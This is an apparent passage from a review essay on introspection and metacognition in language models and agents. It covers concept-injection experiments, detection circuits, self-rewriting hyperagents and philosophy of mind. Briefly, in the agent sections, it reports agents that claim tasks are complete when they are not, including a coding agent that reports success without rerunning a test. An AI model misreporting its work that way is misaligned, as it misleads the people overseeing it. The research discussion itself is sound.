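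When the researchers asked a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. They then added a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The weights and the injections had not changed, so the network already had an ability that the plain question had not elicited.

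To find where the signal went, they translated the states of intermediate layers into word probabilities. The difference between injected and uninjected runs peaked near layer 60 of 64, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern when their models answered "no" despite a real injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

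The reason the document helped is less clear. Average accuracy over trials with and without an injection was about 70 per cent when the prompt correctly stated that researchers had altered the activations, but about 84 per cent when it wrongly stated that they had retrained the weights. Accuracy was also 84 per cent when meaningless filler replaced the document and the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, well below chance. A model's failure under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that it cannot detect injections.

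Some of the shift towards "yes" may reflect general uncertainty, because injections also moved Qwen's answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. But uncertainty would not help the model identify which concept the researchers had injected. When it had to choose from nine concepts, its choices carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right one. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injection could make the right word more likely without any recognition, which would explain Qwen's choices from the list just as it explains their own naming results.

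### A detection circuit and how training produces it

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection through Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer transformer. They used simpler networks, trained to imitate parts of Gemma, to divide its activity into many thousands of features that they could examine and alter separately. Detection took place in two stages:

1. An injection at layer 37 activates "evidence carriers" in the layers that follow. There are hundreds of thousands of these features. Each responds to changes in a preferred direction, and responds more as the change grows.
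2. The carriers suppress "gates", features in layers 45 to 61 that promote the answer "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection. Once the carriers have quietened them, the model can answer "yes".

When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied gate activity from injected runs into uninjected ones, Gemma falsely reported injections up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Disabling the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small group of carriers had much effect on its own.

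A simpler theory is that some concepts' patterns push the model towards answering "yes". If so, when adding pattern A minus pattern B produces a "yes", adding B minus A should push the model the other way. But Gemma detected both differences in 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts. Detection still depended on which concept was injected, even if the model could not name it, and ranged from 97 per cent for trees to zero for monuments.

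Base Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. To find out which stage of training made the difference, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. The ability to detect injections first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, had not produced it.

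They then retrained OLMo themselves with 5,000 preference pairs. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is negative when the model claims an injection more often in trials without one than in trials with one.

| Training | Score (points) |
|---|---|
| Official model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official model after DPO | +9.8 |
| New DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | +14.4 |
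| New DPO, starting from the base model | +8.4 |
| Preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Reversed pairs | −21.8 |

The improvement seems to come from comparing preferred answers with rejected ones, since training on the preferred answers alone did not help. Pairs from any one subject area were enough, and leaving out any one area did no serious harm, so the models were not just learning to answer questions about injections. Preference training may teach the models to answer odd questions with a firm "no" unless a large enough internal disturbance overrides it. Consistent with this, much of the improvement was a drop in false alarms.

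The OLMo versions in the table are all the same kind of transformer, as are the Gemma versions, so the type of network cannot explain why only some of them detect injections. The result also counts against the idea that an engineer must add a monitoring module. After training, however, the network contains separate processes for collecting evidence and for permitting a report. That internal organisation could support an architectural explanation, but training produced it without any change to the design. Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as absent from the base model, but the main gate's characteristic response was present there in a much weaker form, so training may not have built the circuit from nothing.

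The trained models could also detect more changes than they normally reported. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations on every trial raised detection of concepts not used in training by 74.7 percentage points, without any false alarms. An overly high threshold for reporting would explain both improvements.

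### Asking where the change was

A push towards "yes" can look like detection when a model is asked yes-or-no questions. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, concluded that this push explained all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. But when they injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. It could also tell which of two injections was stronger 83 per cent of the time. It managed this only when the injection was in an early layer.

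In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. They used nine sentences, so chance accuracy was 11.1 per cent. They compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe fitted to predict the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
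|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even a transformer with random weights carries a trace of the injection to later tokens, because its attention layers copy information forward. Architecture therefore helps make that information available, but the model needed much more training before it could use the information in an answer. That training did not include preference optimisation, so the finding that base models cannot detect injections does not extend to locating them. Locating one of nine possible changes may be easier than detecting whether a change occurred, since the task takes the change as given and the model needs no threshold for reporting it.

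Rubin and colleagues warn that a high score may not reflect a general ability in the model to inspect its own processing, because the location is so easy to extract. The score was also fragile, falling to 37.7 per cent when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could both detect an injected concept and locate it. They listed ten candidate tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model for the position or "none". In the version described here, the positions were numbered in order. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier text of its own reply to draw on.

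| Model | Concept located | Correct "none" | Random pattern located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 96.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

In all three models, 32 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in the middle layers, called "gate heads", influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it gave. When the researchers took the gate heads' output from an injection at one position and the router heads' output from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. Restoring the gate heads' normal output suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried a location.

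Macar and colleagues had found little role for any individual attention head, perhaps because the tasks differed. Zou and colleagues' models had to carry information from one token to the end of the prompt, which is what attention does. Both studies found that reporting a disturbance requires a step beyond having information about it. This division appeared in models from three developers, which suggests that ordinary training of transformers tends to produce it.

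Zou and colleagues infer too much from the random patterns when they conclude that their models respond to concepts and not to disturbances in general. They chose the layers, strengths and concepts that worked best, but tuned nothing for the random patterns. Random patterns made up half of Rubin and colleagues' injections, so to average 89.6 per cent, OLMo must have located at least 79 per cent of them, even if it located every concept correctly. Rubin and colleagues altered whole sentences rather than single tokens, which may have made random changes easier to locate.

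Other models also respond to plain noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether anything had disturbed their processing of a sentence. When nothing had, no model said "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest noise level, most said "yes" at least 95.9 per cent of the time. Since this was a yes-or-no question, some of the increase could again come from the noise biasing models towards "yes".

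### Predicting and controlling activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a measurement of their own activations, which the researchers had not altered. The idea comes from neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it.

They ran Llama and Qwen models on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence they averaged the activations at one layer, giving $\bar h$, and checked whether the average lay above or below a cut-off $c$ along a chosen axis $w$:

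$$\text{label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar h > c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One axis was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. The model read a series of labeled sentences, then had to label a new one.

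Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It did best on the moral axis and better on high-ranking components than on low-ranking ones, but fell well short of an ideal observer of the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that models can report on a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full range of their activity. They also asked models to write a sentence that would receive a particular label, and the activations moved in the requested direction, again most clearly on the moral axis.

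Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must require both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the report comes from a second-order representation. They found that Li and colleagues' test does not require privileged access, because a model can predict a label on the moral axis by judging whether the sentence is moral, with no reference to its activations.

To remove this shortcut, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the axis. The new axis was still a real direction in the activations, so a model with access to its activations could in principle predict the labels. Accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. For the principal components, they trained classifiers on the word embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to words before any layer processes them. These classifiers predicted at least as well as the models did.

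The classifiers show that success on the original task is no evidence of privileged access. The results with shuffled labels do not prove that models lack access, because an axis fitted to noise may capture very little of the variation in the activations, and Li and colleagues had already found such axes harder to predict.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). Models in that study read a false statement, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and had to predict how strongly each of two competing answers registered in their own layers. Llama 3 70B put the strength of the true answer in the right one of three categories 46 per cent of the time, while a classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" did so 50 per cent of the time. The original study also found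 that injecting the false answer's pattern shifted the model's predictions. Singh and colleagues point out that this would happen if the model were working from the two names and the injection had distorted one of them.

The evidence for control has a similar gap, because a model that writes a kind sentence will have activations typical of kind sentences. To avoid this, *In-Context Neurofeedback* had four models repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on a hidden property of its activations, such as how positive they were, which it had to try to raise. On neutral film-review sentences, measured positivity drifted upwards even when the experimenters rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Feedback had a significant effect in some comparisons across the three datasets, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

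Lindsey also kept the sentence fixed, and found that models could change their activations when told what to aim for. When a prompt told Claude to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the activation pattern for aquariums grew stronger. It grew less when the prompt told Claude not to think about them, but stayed above its usual level. The instruction names the target, so the model only has to process the instruction and doesn't need to read its own state. But the model in *In-Context Neurofeedback* has to work out the target from the scores, which would require some form of monitoring.

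*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model's neurofeedback score might rise. The model may learn from the conversation which sentences score well, it may use access to its activations to choose sentences, or it may change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. Having a different model write the sentences rules out the second possibility, and the control that remains is limited, as the title indicates.

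### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets their first condition, since the text is the same with and without the injection. They object on the second condition because "a researcher altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are always true together in Lindsey's trials, so accurate answers cannot show which one the model is reporting.

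Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but did not change its activations. When the only possible answers were that an injection had occurred or that nothing had happened, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B largely reproduced Lindsey's results on ordinary trials, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model. With this option, Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, failed this version as well.

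The three-way test is fairer, because a model told that it is obsessed with bread might reasonably call that an injected thought if it has no better option. The models' failure on this test shows that they do not reliably detect interventions as such, but they may still have some access to their states. A prompt about bread may leave the network in much the same state as an injection of bread, and a monitor that read this state accurately would flag both. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a real monitor might be unable to identify where a state came from, and they conclude only that the evidence for second-order computation is insufficient.

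This criticism does not overturn the evidence that models have some privileged access to disturbances. It is particularly weak against the location tests, because a push towards "yes" would not help a model choose the right sentence. The circuit studies also found that specific internal processes cause the reports. These findings do not establish a second-order representation, since evidence carriers and gates could work like the threshold rule in Singh and colleagues' example. Zou and colleagues reply that, by Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal anomaly can be introspection if the report is not a direct translation of the change. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about how strictly to define "introspection".

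For reflective capacity, it matters more whether models use this information when judging their own work. In the injection trials, the model judges whether something has disturbed it, not whether its reasoning is sound, and the experimenter has told it what to look for. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. The experimenter inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply, and on the next turn Claude called it an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Lindsey infers that Claude consulted its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say the word. The injection may instead have made "bread" seem a more natural continuation. Either way, Claude's judgement depended on earlier activations that do not appear in the transcript.

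## Language-model agents that revise how they work

The injection experiments changed a network's activations and left the program around it alone. Engineers who build agents usually keep the model's weights fixed and rewrite the surrounding program, or scaffold, so any improvement must come from the new code or from how the code uses the model.

An early example is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues developed in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a critique of what went wrong and applies it to the next attempt. Its designers decided that it should write a critique after each failure, and the loop gives the agent no way to stop writing them if they don't help. Lewis (2026) notes in *Autoreflection* that agent frameworks now routinely schedule reflection passes and store the results in files with names like MEMORY.md.

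### Loops that people design

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents cannot keep improving for long under fixed loops. They focus on metacognition about learning, which includes knowing what one can do, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the learning worked. They call it extrinsic if people decide these things in advance and intrinsic if the agent decides them as it learns. Someone always writes the first version of the program, so the distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

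In STaR, a model attempts problems and trains on the solutions that reached the right answer. People choose the problems, the learning method and how success is measured, so nearly all the metacognition is extrinsic. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own next task and keeps track of the skills it has acquired, but it always learns skills the same way.

Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed loop to fail when the tasks change, because a method that suits reasoning problems may be useless for learning fine motor skills. They also expect it to fail as the agent improves, citing evidence that self-improvement loops lose their effect once a model's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them. They acknowledge having only limited evidence that intrinsic metacognition does better. Voyager beat a version of Voyager that followed an expert's curriculum, but that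 comparison concerns only the choice of tasks.

A system can also perform very well with a fixed learning procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that reached superhuman play in Go and chess with a learning algorithm that people designed and never changed. The rules of these games don't change either, so this example does not contradict the prediction about changing tasks. The paper's own experiments come closer to testing that prediction.

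### A program that rewrites itself

A hyperagent is a single Python program in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. Both call language models whose weights never change. At the start, the task agent calls a model once and returns the reply. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also look up earlier scores and the number of rounds remaining.

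Each round goes as follows:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The parent's meta agent examines previous versions and their results, then writes a modified copy of the whole program.
3. An evaluator runs the copy on a few tasks, and on the rest if it does well enough.
4. If the copy works as a program, it joins the archive with its score.

The chance of picking version $i$ is proportional to

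$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores, and $n_i$ is the number of working copies it has already produced. A version that scores exactly $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ and has four copies gets a weight of 0.10. A version that scores 0.2 lower and has no copies gets 0.12, so the search keeps returning to neglected branches.

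Zhang and colleagues built hyperagents on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier agent that rewrites its own code but uses a fixed, human-written prompt to decide what to improve. This arrangement suits programming, since an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself. On the Polyglot programming benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent and hyperagents from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent.

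The two systems differed more on paper review and robot training. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a machine-learning paper. In robot training, it writes the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs for each system that rewrites itself.

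| Version | Paper review (accuracy) | Robot training (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| The same, with its prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent whose meta agent never changes | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent | 71% | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 63% | 0.348 |

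The starting program scored zero on paper review because its replies were not in the required format, so that score does not measure how well the model could judge papers. One version that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time, which suggests that a program with correctly formatted replies and no judgement would score about 50 per cent. By that estimate, about 50 of the full hyperagent's 71 points came from fixing the format and about 20 from reviewing better.

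Even so, the ablations show that the meta agent had to change in some way. The original meta agent usually failed to fix the format within 100 rounds, while hyperagents that could rewrite the meta agent succeeded. The archive also mattered, because without it each new version replaced the last, even if it was worse, and the program could not return to an earlier version after a harmful edit.

The results partly support Liu and van der Schaar's argument. As they predicted, the older system's fixed prompt failed when the tasks changed, and people had to rewrite it. But with the rewritten prompt, the older system did about as well as the full hyperagent, and neither difference between them was statistically significant. The hyperagent's redesign of its own methods therefore saved human work but did not clearly improve on it. The one visible difference was in robot training, where hyperagents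 nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

### Which half carried the benefit

A high score in paper review could come from a better reviewer or from a better way of producing reviewers. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents from the finished runs a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct.

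They chose one hyperagent from each of five runs by how much its descendants had improved on it:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)} (\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,\text{dist}(i,j)}$$

$D(i)$ is the set of version $i$'s descendants, and $\text{dist}(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. A gain of 10 points counts as 6 in a child and 3.6 in a grandchild. They then transferred either the whole program or one half of it, with every edit to the other half reversed. The meta agent could no longer change itself and had 50 rounds to write a better grader. The table shows each run's gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

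| What moved to the new task | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The worst run with a transferred meta agent gained 54 points and the best run with neither half gained 13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs per row. The meta agent had learned something about improving programs that was useful beyond paper review and robots. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test. The selection rule may exaggerate the contrast between the two halves, because it favours versions that produce good successors over versions that are good at their own tasks.

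The meta agent may have learned something fairly basic. The graders also began at zero because their output was unreadable, and the original meta agent seldom fixed this. Once a grader's output is readable, guessing among the four grades would get a quarter of them right, and OpenAI's o4-mini, the model the graders use, presumably does much better than that. A grader written by people scored 67 per cent on the same problems. Much of the 62-point gain could therefore come from noticing that every score was zero, finding out why, and writing a sensible prompt. Starting every condition with a program whose output is already readable would show how much of the advantage remains.

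The advantage also shrank with time. When all the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred programs reached 64 per cent and those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Transfer gave the search a head start but did not clearly raise the level it could reach.

Zhang and colleagues credit the transfer to two tools that the meta agents wrote for themselves. One tracks each version's score and compares the average of the last five with that of the previous five. The other is a memory file. In one run, it recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that later changes had overcorrected, so that version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers. The meta agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. The program thus monitors and controls its own performance, much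 as in the Metacognitive Loop, except that no engineer specified the monitor.

This credit is based on reading the code, however, and the transferred meta agents differed from the original in other ways. They could also call the model more often in each round, so some of their gain may have come from extra computation. An easy test of the metacognitive explanation would be to fill the tracker and memory with scrambled scores, keeping the code and the amount of computation the same. If the tracker and memory matter for the information they hold, this should remove most of the benefit.

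The meta agent could not change several parts of the system, including the models, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random picking and let the program rewrite the rule. This version averaged 0.491 over paper review and robot training, compared with 0.428 for random picking and 0.532 for the rule designed by people. None of these differences was significant, and the results give no sign that the agent's rule was better than the human one.

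The fixed evaluator matters most for judging what kind of metacognition this is. The meta agent gets each version's score from an outside program that has the right answers or runs the simulation, so it has to interpret the scores but never estimate them. Liu and van der Schaar would call this shared metacognition, in which people set the goals and measures and the agent manages its learning within them. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the experiments do not show the lasting improvement that Liu and van der Schaar's argument is about.

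### Managers who order revisions

Many agents do work that no program can score. Scaffolds for such work often include a manager, a model that reviews what the other models write and can send it back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether the power to send work back helps. Teams wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all played by language models.

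Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. In the hierarchical team, the manager could order up to two revisions. In the flat team, the manager could only comment and pass the work on, and the run ended after the critic had reviewed the draft. Both teams therefore had monitoring, but only the hierarchical team had the power to order changes. The comparison is imperfect because the hierarchical manager also read everything the team had written, while the flat manager read only the latest piece.

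The hierarchical teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens than the flat teams, about 74,800 per report against 49,400, and their reports scored slightly lower. Five language models rated every report from 1 to 5, and the average for usefulness was 4.62 for the hierarchical teams and 4.72 for the flat teams. The flat teams also scored higher on clarity, but that result is fragile because it narrowly missed significance under an alternative test and one of the five judges tended to favour the hierarchical teams. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote them, and they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to even.

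Among the hierarchical reports, clarity was about 0.14 points lower for each revision the manager ordered. The manager may send back drafts that were weak to begin with, so this does not show that revision reduced clarity. The estimate also halves when we exclude three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision and the program blocked it.

The drafts are better evidence. The hierarchical writer's first draft was as long as the flat team's report and hedged about as much. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, the second draft had about two more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per thousand words. The typical revision kept 88 per cent of the previous draft, and no revision was a substantial rewrite. Agachan and colleagues conclude that when told to revise, the writer softened its claims without reconsidering the analysis. More hedging could be an improvement if the first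 draft's claims were too strong, and word counts cannot show whether they were. But a writer that had reconsidered the analysis would probably have changed more of the text.

Agachan and colleagues infer that a manager is worth adding when it can verify something and does harm when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment does not test whether verification helps. A program could check only the specifications listed in the reports, and 85 of the 86 reports had every one right, so there was almost nothing to correct.

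Hyperagents fit the rule better, because the meta agent worked from measured scores. They also suggest another reason for the teams' poor results. A bad edit does little harm to a hyperagent, because the archive keeps the older version and the best-scoring version is chosen at the end. The report-writing team delivered its last draft, even if the first was better. Hyperagents without their archive had the same problem and did badly despite having measured scores. Letting the manager choose between the two drafts would be a simple way to find out how much of the harm comes from poor judgement and how much from discarding the first draft.

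### A layer or the whole system

These experiments bear on a dispute about where an agent's monitoring belongs. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual agent as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. They argue that it lacks a metacognitive layer to monitor the whole run and step in when it goes wrong. Retry loops like Reflexion's come closest, but they usually revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unsupervised. As one reason for adding the layer, they cite MIRROR, a test of 16 models, which also found that models can have signals of their own reliability and not act on them.

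They propose to measure monitoring by behaviour, for instance by giving an agent unsolvable tasks and checking whether it notices, or by varying difficulty and checking whether it adjusts its effort to match. This measure works for any agent whose run an observer can record, whatever its design. That fits poorly with their claim that good monitoring requires a separate level above the loop, and they concede that a purely neural agent could in principle meet their criteria. They report no experiments, so the need for a separate level remains a hypothesis.

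The main example from Upreti and colleagues also makes the layer hard to tell apart from ordinary good design. A coding agent changes `<` to `<=` to fix a failing test, accidentally undoes the change in a later edit, and reports success without rerunning the test. They attribute this to memory, planning and control flow rather than a lack of monitoring. But an agent that reran the test before reporting would be checking its own work, and a single line in the control flow could add this check.

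*Agentic Large Language Models* holds that metacognition may arise in the system as a whole. It describes agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed they were not. People make many checks on their own work out of habit, but someone has to build them into agents as tests, verification steps or separate monitors. The book compares a scaffold's files to a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of a person's memory if the person reliably consults it. It acknowledges that there is little evidence so far about self-knowledge in agents at work, as opposed to models on their own.

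Both positions allow monitoring to happen outside the model, but they disagree about whether it needs a separate component. Hyperagents partly support each position. Their tracker and memory were distinct pieces of code, as a layer would be, but monitoring also required a model to read them, work out what had gone wrong and write the next edit.

Lewis goes further and attributes reflective capacity to the loop itself. In OpenClaw, a popular framework, an agent loads files describing its identity and memory each time it wakes, and it can edit those files. Any language model can run inside this loop. Lewis argues that the design lets a system observe its own conditions, reason about them and change its configuration based on the results. The evidence is what agents posted publicly on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Timing data help rule out human authors for the three agents Lewis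 studies, but the agents could still be imitating human writing. An agent could also meet Lewis's criteria without being able to tell its good work from its bad, because the criteria allow its reasoning about itself to be wrong. Running several models with the same unchanged files, and scoring how well each corrects its mistakes, would show how much the loop contributes.

A scaffold that monitors is always architecture, meaning a program built around a model. It is also metacognition if the agent is defined as the model and scaffold together, and if the scaffold's assessments are related to the quality of the work and change what the agent does. The hyperagent that found its reviews too lenient and rewrote its criteria meets both conditions. The model inside it did not improve, and without the memory file it would have no record that version 66 had failed.

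A scaffold can look reflective without meeting this standard. The manager of the report-writing team did change what the writer did, but Agachan and colleagues compared the drafts by their wording rather than by the judges' scores, so nobody knows whether the drafts it sent back were worse than the ones it let through. If they were no worse, the manager was an extra layer of architecture that raised the team's token use by half without giving it metacognition.

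## Whether metacognition can be separated from architecture

Adding a monitoring scaffold to an agent changes both its architecture and its metacognition. If the two always changed together, it would be a mistake to ask which of them explains reflective capacity. Philosophers have argued about similar questions for decades, and an example makes their arguments easier to judge. Suppose an agent tries to prove a theorem by induction, fails at the same step 20 times, and then tries to derive a contradiction instead.

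### Multiple realisability

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be one kind of brain state, because people and octopuses can both be in pain even though their nervous systems have little in common. Functionalists concluded that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* attributes the simplest version of this view to Putnam. In that version, a mental state is a state of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose current state and input determine what it does next.

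The same reasoning applies to monitoring:

1. A process counts as monitoring because of what it does, which is to assess other processing in a way that can affect what happens next.
2. Very different mechanisms can do this.
3. So monitoring is not the same thing as any one of those mechanisms, and an explanation that cites monitoring can hold for all of them.

The second premise has good support. In work by Anderson's team, a learner counted missing rewards. The Tiny Recursive Model derives a halting estimate from its internal state, and the hyperagents wrote code to compare recent scores with earlier ones.

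David Marr, who studied vision, made a related distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the machinery that carries out the procedure. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives an example of two procedures for the same problem. A machine can draw inferences from English sentences by applying complicated rules to the English, or it can translate the sentences into a logical notation and apply simpler rules to the translation.

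Ji and colleagues adapt Marr's levels to metacognition. Their top level contains the functions of monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation, and the next contains procedures that carry them out, such as repeated revision. They replace Marr's third level, the machinery, with the interfaces, workflows and lines of accountability around a system. This suits their interest in governance, but it leaves no separate level for asking whether the type of network matters.

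A defender of the architectural explanation can accept the whole argument but reply that it proves little, because the three monitors have the same function only under a rough description. A count of missing rewards shows that something is wrong, while a halting estimate gives the chance that a particular answer is right. We need a finer description to explain why one agent notices a subtle gap in its induction and another notices only that it keeps failing, and that difference may lie in the architecture.

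The argument also leaves open how easily each mechanism can support reflection. On the hidden-state task, an LSTM's uncertainty estimates were far less accurate than those of Mamba or a transformer after similar training. Multiple realisability is therefore evidence that reflection doesn't need one particular architecture, but some architectures may still make it much easier.

### The collapse objection

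A monitor can do nothing unless it has some connection to the process it controls, and connections between parts look like facts about architecture. This suggests an argument that the two explanations are really one:

1. An agent exercises metacognitive control only if its assessment of its own processing affects that processing.
2. The assessment can have this effect only through a causal connection.
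3. The connections between an agent's parts belong to its architecture.
4. So metacognitive control is a feature of architecture, and there is nothing to separate.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and the third is true if "architecture" is defined broadly enough, but the conclusion does not follow. Block and Fodor (1972) distinguish claims about types, or kinds of thing, from claims about tokens, or individual instances. They point out that an identity between types implies an identity between tokens, but not the reverse. For example, every payment of a debt is also some physical event, such as a coin changing hands or a bank's computer updating a record, but the type "payment" is not identical to any type of physical event. Similarly, every instance of monitoring can be an instance of some architecture without monitoring being a kind of architecture.

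A functional organisation is less specific than any configuration that implements it. "The agent estimates whether its method will work and drops the method when the estimate is low" could be true of a single transformer or of a scaffold with a separate critic. The description still supports predictions. The agent should drop the method at about the same point if an equally accurate critic supplies the estimate, and it should persist for longer if someone inflates the estimate.

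A connection is also not enough for metacognition, because it may carry a worthless signal. Sghaier and colleagues solved many more pencil puzzles when they used a model's halting estimate to choose among its answers than when they chose at random. The network and its weights were the same in both cases, so the quality of a monitoring signal can vary while the architecture stays fixed.

The architectural explanation is informative only if "architecture" means something narrow, such as a type of network, a set of modules or a scaffold. Someone could defend the objection by also counting everything that training puts into the weights. Preference training would then have changed OLMo's architecture when it taught the model to detect injections, although the design stayed the same. Any lasting difference in behaviour between two agents would be architectural, so no experiment could count against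 the explanation.

The metacognitive explanation can also become trivial. If a researcher says the agent dropped induction because it has metacognitive control, and the only evidence of this control is that it dropped induction, the explanation merely redescribes the event. The doctor in Molière's play makes the same mistake when he explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Researchers can avoid this by identifying the agent's self-assessment separately from the behaviour, as Kumaran and colleagues did with models' confidence.

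The explanation must also be falsifiable. A program that switched methods every hour, regardless of progress, would eventually drop induction without monitoring anything. A description such as "one part of the system responds to another" fits this program and almost every other, so it doesn't explain why some of them reflect.

### Block's look-up table

A few more problems would expose the program that switches every hour, because it would also abandon methods that were about to succeed. But Block argues that no amount of behavioural evidence would be enough for some systems, such as a machine that passes an hour-long conversation test by looking up its replies.

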